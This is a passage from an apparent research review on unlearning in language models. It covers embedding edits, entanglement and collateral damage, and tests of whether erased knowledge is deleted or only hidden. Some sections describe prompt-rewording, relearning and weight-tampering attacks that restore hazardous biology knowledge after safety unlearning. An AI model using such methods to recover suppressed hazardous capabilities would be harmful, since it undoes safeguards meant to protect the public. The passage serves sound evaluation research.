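Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten facts could be recovered. They trained the edited models to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted them 200 times to see how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the method with the known weights leaked least. But for numerical details, SimNPO was just as resistant as the method with the known weights. So a method can sometimes make a model forget robustly even when it barely targets the weights that store the facts.

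The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues tested whether it helps to target the weights that existing techniques select, and the poor scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex suggest why it might not. Guo and colleagues found the weights in a different way and got better results. Boglioni and colleagues did not try to locate the weights. Together, these experiments suggest that locating the weights accurately would help, and that most current techniques don't do so.

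Boglioni and colleagues put the forget and retain facts into separate weights by design, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such a localised way. They suggest confining sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during training. Even in their experiment, the weights holding each group of facts were scattered at random through most of the network, so scattered knowledge can evidently be removed if someone knows which weights hold it and those weights hold little else that matters.

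### The overlooked token embeddings

Most searches for stored knowledge concentrate on the MLPs. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that this overlooks an important place, the embeddings, which are the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embedding of a token from "Hogwarts" may already contain a lot of information about Harry Potter, and editing the MLPs does not change it.

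Their method, EMBER, edits embeddings in three steps.

1. It collects the tokens in 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones, and breaks their embeddings down into shared directions. Each direction may contribute to only 1% of these tokens, which encourages it to stand for something specific.
2. It selects directions that contribute much more to tokens found only in the concept sentences than to tokens found only in the unrelated ones. A language model then checks that the selected tokens fit the concept.
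3. It subtracts those directions from the embeddings of the concept's tokens:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept-related parts)

With δ = 1, EMBER removes exactly the part of the embedding it identified, though removing more than that often worked better. The edit leaves the rest in place. For instance, after EMBER and an edit to the MLPs, a Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter.

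Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis. On its own, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, while accuracy on similar subjects fell from 92.4% to 85.4%. It edited the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. The direction of the edit matters, because adding random noise of matching size to the same embeddings only reduced concept accuracy to 76.9%.

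They then combined EMBER with methods that edit the MLPs and retrained the edited models on a small set of paragraphs about each concept. SNMF, one of these methods, finds concept-related directions in the MLPs in a similar way and removes them from the weights. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts, where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning |
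|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 43.4% | 56% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 29.9% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 32.9% | 55% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 29.2% | 42% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 37.7% | about 44% |

Before relearning, the Llama models treated with RMU scored almost the same with and without EMBER, so ordinary questions would not have revealed any difference. After relearning, their scores differed by 23 points. Some of the regained accuracy may be new learning from the paragraphs rather than leftover knowledge, but that should help both models.

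The slower relearning could mean that the missing knowledge had been stored in the embeddings, but it could also mean that later layers still store the facts and fail to retrieve them. Retrieval starts from the embedding, so it may fail if the embedding of "Hogwarts" no longer points to the right subject.

EMBER also has drawbacks. When the models had to write their own answers, adding EMBER to CRISP or RMU raised accuracy on the erased concepts by 4 to 8 points, though accuracy remained far below its original level. The edits can also disrupt words that are used in other contexts. After SNMF and EMBER had erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Such failures were most common with words closely tied to the concept, and they also occurred after methods that don't change the embeddings.

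Suslik and colleagues point out that editing English tokens would not suppress a concept when someone asks about it in another language. They also suspect that embeddings may be a poor target for very narrow or rare concepts. A rare technical term often has no token of its own, so the model has to assemble its meaning in later layers from fragments that also occur in many other words.

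## Does shared structure inside the network make removal harder?

A developer who knows which weights store a model's knowledge of biology may still be unable to remove that knowledge cleanly if the model also uses those weights for medicine or farming. Researchers have long suspected that this entanglement makes unlearning harder, but the early evidence was indirect. Most studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model, so the data or the method could also have explained the results. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and methods the same and changed the model.

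### Six models trained on the same articles

The experiment used six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment were a separate group, and the rest of Wikipedia was the retain set. One model was trained in the ordinary way. The other five were trained with a procedure that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights, one each for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of training.

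To check that this separated biology from other subjects, the researchers averaged the final-layer representations of each text into a single vector. They then compared the vectors for biology with those for the retain set in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares how spread out each group is with how far apart the groups are.
- The maximum mean discrepancy is the measure that LEOPARD minimises.
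- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one cloud of vectors would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

Biology became more separate by all three measures as the special procedure covered more of the training. The biggest increase came between 40% and 60% coverage.

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from each model with weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent combines training on the retain set with a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the retain set and pushes the weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the models when the average loss on biology texts had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct next token roughly a third less probability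 than before. The table shows how much more the ordinary model lost than the most separated models.

| Method | Loss of retained knowledge | Loss on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear difference |

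The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing, because it split the six models into the same two groups as the separation measures did. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that its factor of four reflects only tiny differences. The model with 20% special training, which belonged to the less separated group, also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models.

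The results from all three methods still agree, and they are probably the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. They aren't proof, because the special training changed more than the representations. It also steered biology knowledge towards one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Storing knowledge that compactly may itself make it easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement by itself.

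The experiment also provides little evidence about residual knowledge, because the researchers did not ask the edited models questions about biology or run a relearning test. A 0.4 rise in loss does not show that the knowledge of biology is gone. These models are also hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones Gandikota and colleagues edited with ELM.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, fill part of this gap with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before any unlearning, they trained a model to move its representations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. An ordinary unlearning method then worked better than it did on the unmodified model. Using the same separation during unlearning also made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Without the separation, 32 steps of further training reversed more than half of the unlearning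 achieved by the SimNPO method. These results support the idea that entanglement makes removal harder, though the separating step trains on the forget texts and may disturb what the model knows about them.

### Damage concentrates near the target

If shared representations spread the damage, knowledge closest to the forget set should suffer most. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying an example's representation x by a list of weights w and adding up the results. A developer uses gradient ascent to make it forget one training example, x_f. Each step changes the weights as follows:

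new w = w + 2η · e_f · x_f

Here η is the step size and e_f is the model's current error on the example. The model's prediction for any other example, x_q, therefore changes by 2η · e_f · (x_q · x_f), where x_q · x_f is the overlap between the two representations. If the representations are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the prediction stays the same.

The model's original errors on x_f and x_q are almost uncorrelated, so the change is about as likely to correct the error on x_q as to worsen it. On average, these effects nearly cancel, leaving only the square of the change. Compared with a model retrained without x_f, the extra squared error on x_q is proportional to (x_q · x_f)², apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Halving the overlap between the two examples therefore reduces the extra error to about a quarter.

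Real networks are nonlinear, so Dolgova and Stich also tested image classifiers. They deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared several unlearning methods with retraining from scratch. One method, influence unlearning, estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted pictures.

| Accuracy | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning |
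|---|---|---|---|
| All retained training pictures | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| All test pictures | 72.1% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Couches in the test | 49.6% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

Influence unlearning gives almost the same average results as retraining. But it makes the classifier misclassify a quarter of the remaining couches, which were not targeted for removal.

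Language models show a similar pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the closer a retained text's representation is to the forget set, the more the model's answer to it changes after unlearning. According to *RA$^2$* (2026), an edited model can answer a harmless question correctly but fail when the prompt also mentions something close to the removed subject. The damage that ELM did to safe biology questions fits this pattern.

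In image generators too, methods that remove a concept more thoroughly tend to do more damage to related concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen ways of removing concepts such as horses from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A concept leaks if the model still draws it from an indirect prompt, such as drawing a horse when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack. Averaged over five concepts, STEREO cut leaks from 58.7% to 3.5%, but accuracy at drawing related things, such as donkeys, fell to 18% of its original level. SEOT kept 85% of that accuracy but leaked 24.5% of the time. No method blocked more than 90% of direct requests while keeping more than 80% of the accuracy on related things. The damage also grew with the overlap between the target's internal representations and those of its neighbours. After STEREO,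 accuracy on the neighbours was 32% of its original level for castles (overlap 0.27) and under 2% for dogs (overlap 0.89). This comparison is a little unfair, because the neighbours of "dog" included puppies and Labradors, which a model with dogs removed arguably should not be able to draw.

### Connections among the facts to be forgotten

The facts in a forget set are also connected to one another. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied whether these connections affect which facts survive removal. They drew one graph for the Harry Potter books and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, and links any two that appear in the same chapter. The senators' graph links 1,550 entities that Wikipedia articles mention together.

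Each prompt then gets a connection score:

score = sum, over the entities it names, of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

Here "steps" is the number of links between the entity and the nearest member of a chosen set of central entities, such as the main characters. A prompt that names one central character and one character a single step away scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85. Every added name raises the score, so it depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the fact behind it.

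Shah and colleagues removed both subjects from four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They used two methods: WHP, which Eldan and Russinovich developed to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, and gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a retain set. Before unlearning, recall correlated positively with the score, at +0.39 to +0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at +0.16 to +0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative for every combination of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25.

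Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP hides the answers and leaves the underlying connections intact, while gradient ascent damages the connections. The claim about WHP is plausible, but partly because WHP sometimes removed very little. In the largest model, it lowered recall of facts about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while gradient ascent lowered recall to 29.4%. Most of the original correlation could therefore have survived WHP along with the facts.

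The linear example suggests an explanation for the negative correlation after gradient ascent. Each step that makes one forget text less probable also affects facts whose representations overlap with it, so a fact that shares structure with many other forget texts is damaged as each of them is suppressed. Shah and colleagues offer much the same explanation. If it is right, overlap with retained knowledge makes an erasure more harmful, and overlap with other target facts makes it more thorough. But Shah and colleagues did not measure weights or representations, and the correlations are weak. Even at −0.25, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

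### Do the connections cause the difference?

Shah and colleagues argue that they do, based on an experiment in which they rewrote prompts to change the score. For each subject, they had a language model add names to 100 low-scoring prompts and remove names from 100 high-scoring ones. They then compared how much the unlearned models recalled before and after the rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | Recall after WHP | Recall after gradient ascent |
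|---|---|---|
| More names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The effects are large and match the signs of the correlations. But the rewriting changed much more than the number of connections. One prompt about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends during "the battle" was rewritten to name the spell, the battle, a location and two of the friends. Another prompt, which listed four students, the Room of Requirement and Lord Voldemort, became "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle." Shah and colleagues compared embeddings to check that the meaning stayed similar, but this check evidently missed a lot. For example, one rewritten prompt says Senator Paul Wellstone voted against a law in 2003, although he died in 2002.

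The names and details added to the prompt are hints that could alone explain why recall rose after WHP. The scoring makes this more likely, because the judging models were not shown the prompt. They were instructed to estimate what share of a response was objectively verifiable, so a response that mostly repeated details from the prompt might have counted as recall.

Hints do not explain why more names reduced recall after gradient ascent. The training may have taught the model to respond badly to text that resembles the forget set. A prompt full of Harry Potter names closely resembles that set, unlike a prompt about several students in a hidden room. The edited Zephyr model in Diamant and colleagues' tests may have learned a similar response to biology. If so, the experiment shows that wording affects whether an edited model outputs information it still holds, but not that a fact's connections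 determine whether it survives.

Another result in the same paper fits poorly with the causal claim. Shah and colleagues also rewrote each prompt in emotional, logical and authoritative forms. The authoritative form of "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" was a request from a Hogwarts records official to confirm the house. Authoritative prompts had the highest average connection scores for both subjects. If a higher score reduces recall after gradient ascent, recall should have been lower with these prompts than with the originals. It was 5 to 17 percentage points higher across all four models and both subjects.

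Both results can be true, because Shah and colleagues calculated the correlations after removing average differences between the forms. Among authoritative prompts alone, those with higher scores still did worse. But something other than the score must then have raised recall for authoritative prompts as a group, by enough to outweigh any harm from their higher scores. The paper's regression does not identify this factor. At a fixed score, the regression associates the authoritative form with slightly lower recall.

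### Facts learned from the same paragraph

A more direct way to test the effect of connections is to change how a model learns the facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) does this with invented people, whom no model could have read about. One paragraph describes Richard Perry, who was born in Maryland, works as an airline pilot and is married to Parker Ross. A real person might want a model to forget their marriage but not their career.

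Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the same facts in different arrangements, then tried to remove some of them. They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the target facts and subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. They scored each attempt by how quickly the target facts disappeared compared with the others. A score of 0.5 means that the target facts and the others disappeared at the same rate.

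Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when the model had learned each fact from its own short text, but close to 0.5 in almost every case when it had learned the facts from paragraphs that also contained facts to keep. Removal worked better when the researchers targeted every fact in a paragraph. It also worked better when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence, even though the facts still appeared side by side.

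The facts and the unlearning methods stayed the same, so the arrangement of the training text must have made the difference. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model learns intertwined facts together and then cannot easily lose them separately. They cite earlier work in which a model's representation of a person's name came to carry all the facts from that person's biography. They did not check for this inside their own models, and they tested only fine-tuned knowledge, which a model may store differently from what it learns in its original training. If the result does carry over, hazardous knowledge would be harder to remove in subjects like virology, where textbooks and papers probably mix hazardous and harmless facts in the same paragraphs.

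Facts were harder to remove if the model had seen them, but not the facts to be kept, in three wordings instead of one. Removal became easier if the facts to be kept, or all the facts, had the extra wordings, perhaps because a model that has seen many wordings organises its knowledge more neatly.

### Predicting which facts will resist

If structure matters, developers might be able to tell in advance which facts will be hard to remove. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to do so by tracing circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular answer. They first ran an unlearning procedure to find facts that vanished easily and facts that persisted, and traced the typical circuit for each group in the original model. Any other fact then gets a difficulty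 score:

difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

Here s_easy and s_hard are the similarities of the fact's circuit to the typical easy circuit and the typical hard circuit. A fact with an s_easy of 0.8 and an s_hard of 0.6 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, which is on the easy side.

The test of the score used a model with 1 billion parameters and a collection of facts about invented authors. Across four unlearning methods, effectiveness averaged 57.8 points on the standard forget set, 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy and 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard. Removing the hard set also damaged retained knowledge slightly more. The easy facts relied on a small number of heavily used connections in the early and middle layers. The hard facts relied on deeper connections, including more that few other facts used.

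This fits the idea that distributed knowledge is harder to remove, but the score may be less general than it looks. Computing it requires a trial run of unlearning to find the typical circuits. It also correlates only weakly (−0.27) with an earlier measure of difficulty, so at least one of the two measures must leave out much of what makes a fact hard to remove.

Shah and colleagues trained a model to predict recall from a prompt's connection score, its form, the subject, the unlearning method and the size of the language model. Its AUROC reached 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. When they trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict collateral damage by checking a forget set against the knowledge that unlearning might harm, before anyone changes the model.

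### Frequency as a rival explanation

Well-connected facts tend to be famous, so they appear many times in a model's training data. Frequency could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of entanglement. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the models forget the answers to questions about either the frequent group or a rare one.

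In the smallest model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, but the model still scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group when the researchers gave it the start of a biography and let it fill in the employer. In OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public, real facts such as capital cities were also harder to remove when they appeared at least 100 times as often as others in the training data.

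This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that well-connected facts survived gradient ascent less often. The forget sets may explain the difference. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned frequent and rare facts separately, with the same kinds of question for each person. Shah and colleagues built their forget sets from whole books and articles, where the central characters and senators come up constantly, so gradient ascent probably targeted the best-connected facts far more often. Neither study varied frequency and connections independently, so the two effects can't be separated.

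Across models of 20 to 210 million parameters, the larger ones stopped answering questions about the target people while keeping more of their ability to complete those people's biographies. When Krishnan and colleagues instead trained the smallest model to reply "I don't know", its score on completing the biographies never fell below 98%.

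## Has knowledge that no longer shows been deleted or only hidden?

A model that replies "I don't know" may have lost the answer, or training may only have stopped it from giving the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the difference precise with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a model learned that year from its training texts. If unlearning fully removes the date, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases, so nobody could work out the year by studying them. In the notation of information theory:

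I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Answers that a model can work out from what it still knows are a separate problem.

Nobody can check this condition directly in a large model, so researchers use several tests. From least to most sensitive, they are direct questions, reworded questions, probes, inspection of the weights, and relearning.

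### Questions, word probabilities and probes

Direct questions detect only what a model readily outputs. Rewording them can reveal knowledge that an edit suppressed only for some phrasings, as reverse questions did with the facts about the Challenger. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* by rewording the WMDP biology questions in several ways. A Zephyr-7B model edited with ELM scored about 30% on the original questions but 57.3% under one kind of rewording, compared with 66.5% for the unedited model.

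No rewording had a comparable effect after RMU. But only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were valid answers, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid reply as a random guess, worth 25%. RMU's near-chance score is therefore partly due to garbled replies rather than missing knowledge.

A tester can also look at the probabilities of words that the model does not output. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) did this to check whether the internal trace of a subject, such as a person, fades along with the name in the model's answers. Their method, ERUF, finds the direction that separates a model's activations on prompts about the subject from its activations on other prompts. It dampens that direction, then trains a LoRA edit to reproduce the effect. To measure the trace, they added up the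 probabilities of up to ten words associated with the subject over the first ten tokens of each answer, then divided the total by the same total for the original model.

| Model and method | Answers that name the subject | Probability of associated words (original model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ERUF | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B, ERUF | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 8B, ERUF | 3.3% | 11.0 |
| Llama 3B, ERUF | 0.0% | 3.1 |
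| Llama 8B, ReGLU (an earlier method) | 1.5% | 13.1 |

In the last three cases, the name almost disappeared from the answers while the associated words became several times more probable. The low values are harder to interpret because ERUF's training directly penalises the probability of the subject's name, and the measure sometimes includes parts of that name. Indirect prompts, which provide better evidence, recovered information about the subject from the original Llama 8B 63.9% of the time and from the ERUF version 20.2% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues describe this as a weakening of the trace and do not claim that it proves deletion.

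Probes can find information that never affects the output, but only if it is present in the model's representations. Linear probes had scored near chance on every layer of ELM's edited Zephyr. When Jang and colleagues probed a model edited this way on the reworded questions, the probes identified the correct answers far more often. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the original questions had not activated it. Deeb and Roger make the same point about RMU, whose models pass probing tests but still reveal information in response to some adversarial prompts.

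### Concept vectors that survive in the weights

Inspecting the weights avoids this problem, because the weights don't change with the prompt. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at the fixed vectors that neurons add to a representation. Multiplying such a vector by the matrix that a model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the neuron makes more probable. For one neuron, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call a vector with such a clear theme a concept vector.

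The researchers searched 352,256 vectors in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. GPT-4 rated how clear each candidate's theme was, and the researchers reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about the vector's concept but had little effect on answers about other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors.

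The table shows how several unlearning methods changed LLaMA2-7B-chat. The first column of figures compares the concept vector's top 200 tokens before and after the edit, and the other two compare the wording of the model's answers. In all three, 1 means identical. MEMIT rewrites the MLPs of a few layers, while "Needle" damages only the concept vector.

| Method | Top tokens of the concept vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
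|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MEMIT | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Needle | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Gradient ascent and RMU changed the answers a great deal but hardly changed the concept vectors. This is not very surprising for RMU, because it normally edits only three layers and most of the concept vectors probably lie in others. Needle changed a single vector, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and this substantially changed answers about the concept while leaving other answers almost the same. But a similarity of 0.53 means that the model could still say a good deal about the concept, so other weights must store part of it.

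A surviving vector would be harmless if nothing could activate it. Hong and colleagues tested whether prompts could still activate the vectors for ten concepts. On ordinary questions, the vectors' average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain set. Automatically generated adversarial prompts raised the unlearned model's average to 3.51, well above the original model's level on ordinary questions. Prompts in a less common language lowered it to 1.26, perhaps because the model uses other vectors for that language.

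Damaging the vector made the adversarial prompts much less effective. Answers about the concept stayed below a similarity of about 0.05, while answers about other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. These ten concepts were unusually favourable because Hong and colleagues chose ones whose vectors captured a lot of the knowledge and overlapped little. The whole collection also leaves out concepts without a clear vector of their own and knowledge stored outside the MLPs.

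### Why relearning needs unrelated facts and a comparison model

Relearning, which means retraining a model on the forgotten facts, can detect knowledge that no one knows how to find in the weights. But it also teaches the model those facts, so an improvement could mean either that the model recovered old knowledge or that it learned the facts again from scratch.

Deeb and Roger avoid this as Guo and colleagues did with their athletes, by retraining the edited model on a random part of the forgotten facts and testing it only on the rest. The facts have to be independent, like the years of unrelated events, so that any improvement on the tested facts must come from information still in the weights. The retraining works by undoing a general tendency to suppress such facts.

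They applied this test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts to forget came from one of three datasets: years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%.

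This ratio overstates recovery a little. A model that had lost everything would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so if the original model scored 70%, the recovery rate after complete removal would be about 36%. That is still far below 88%. Deeb and Roger also made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the years.

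The results were different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were the birth years of people with invented names. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35%, roughly what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores knowledge more superficially than the original training does. If so, the many unlearning experiments on invented people make removal look easier than it is.

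Because the birthdays were invented, the test could also include a control model that had never learned them. After training on some of the birthdays, this model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Any relearning test needs a control like this, with the same general abilities and the same retraining.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-3B with facts about invented authors. They trained one model only on the authors to be retained, and unlearned the others from a model trained on all of them. The scores measure how readily each model reproduces the answers to be forgotten. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that treats the forget texts as bad answers.

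| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on retained texts | After retraining on retained and forgotten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |

Before retraining, the RMU model scored lower on the forgotten authors than the model that had never been trained on them. After both were retrained on the same texts, the RMU model scored nine times as high as the other model. New learning from those texts can explain only a small part of the difference, since the other model's score rose by 0.018.

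Even training on texts about the retained authors restored much of what gradient ascent had suppressed. Chen and colleagues point out that training can change a weight only if the training text activates the weight's input. An edit to weights the model uses only for the forgotten material would therefore remain after training on other texts. The recovery suggests that much of gradient ascent's edit was to weights the model also uses for other authors.

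### Relearning after ELM

In Gandikota and colleagues' own relearning test, most of ELM's erasure survived. A later, harsher set of tests gave a much worse result. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues, including Gandikota, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal vectors, and recorded the best score in each category.

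ELM lowered the score from 70% to 24%, which is chance. The best prompt attack raised it to 38%, and the best attack on the model itself raised it to 71%, as high as the original model scored under the same kind of attack. For six of the other methods, attacks on the model raised the score to between 57% and 67%. TAR, a method designed to resist such tampering, held the score to 36%, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text, so its resistance may come from general damage.

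Che and colleagues retrained the models on biology papers, some of them from the forget set, so part of the recovery may be new learning. Most of it is unlikely to be, because each retraining run used at most 128 texts and 16 steps, and a model could hardly learn the answers to most of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from that. On this evidence, ELM mostly hid the knowledge in this model.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

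Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort forgetting by whether abilities the model was meant to keep also collapse, and whether brief retraining restores what the model lost. A clean erasure would be irreversible and leave those other abilities intact. They mainly tested three versions of gradient ascent, two versions of NPO, and training on random labels. The forget sets for the model Yi-6B were computer code and abstracts of scientific papers.

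After a single request to forget, accuracy on the forget set fell by up to about 20 points from 78.9%, and retraining on the same texts restored it to roughly 77%. The model's other abilities declined only modestly, so this forgetting was mild and reversible. Xu and colleagues then made 100 requests in a row and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table below shows the results for gradient ascent. The last column measures how far the model's representations of the forget texts moved from their original positions, averaged over layers.

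| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, after unlearning → after retraining | Retain accuracy, after unlearning → after retraining | Movement before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 |

At the middle learning rate, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, including what it was supposed to keep, but retraining restored all of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that small changes, particularly near the output, can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal processing intact. The highest learning rate caused permanent loss, but it also destroyed the model. Accuracy before retraining would not have shown which collapse was permanent, but how far the representations moved differed between the two by a factor of more than ten.

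Some of the recovery is probably new learning, because the retraining used the forgotten texts themselves. Accuracy on them even ended slightly above its original level. Extra training on the same texts is a simpler explanation for this than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen the relevant features.

They came closest to a clean erasure with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose to only 31.5% after retraining on unrelated texts. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the hedge is justified because this retraining used none of the forget set, while a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The method also did considerable damage to retain accuracy, which remained 12 points below its original level.

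### A network small enough to read

Large models are too complicated to see exactly what retraining restores, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies networks with only two layers. Each network receives a row of yes-or-no variables and has to detect whether any of several clauses holds. Each clause stands in for a concept and holds when every variable in a particular set is true, such as variables 3, 6, 8 and 11. After training, some neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so researchers can tell from the weights which clauses the network has learned. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

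The researchers made networks forget one clause but still detect the others. They then retrained the networks on only the other clauses and checked whether the networks again detected the forgotten clause at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data.

- After removal with task vectors, the clause returned in 83% of runs, after a median of 14 passes.
- After gradient ascent, it returned in 46% of runs, after a median of 37 passes.
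- After distillation, it never returned. In this method, a second network learns to imitate the first, using only data without the forgotten clause.

The weights explain the difference. After gradient ascent or task vectors, the weights for the forgotten clause pointed in almost the same direction as before, so the clause was still plainly readable. The distilled networks' weights were arranged differently.

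The researchers considered two reasons why training on other clauses might bring a forgotten one back. The edit might have pushed the clause only just below the point of detection, so that any small random change could restore it. Or the clauses might share parts of the network, so that training on some of them pushes the weights for all of them back towards their original values. To tell which, the researchers measured how much of the weights' movement during retraining lay along the line between the edited and original weights. The average share was between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random movement would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables.

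This supports the second explanation. The measure does not distinguish movement back along the line from movement further away, but the clause's return suggests that the weights moved back. The network probably didn't recover the clause just by outputting "yes" more often, because the distilled networks received the same retraining and never recovered it. We don't know whether the same mechanism operates in a language model, but it would explain why retraining on some forgotten facts, or even on retained ones, brings back other forgotten facts.

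### When hiding may be enough

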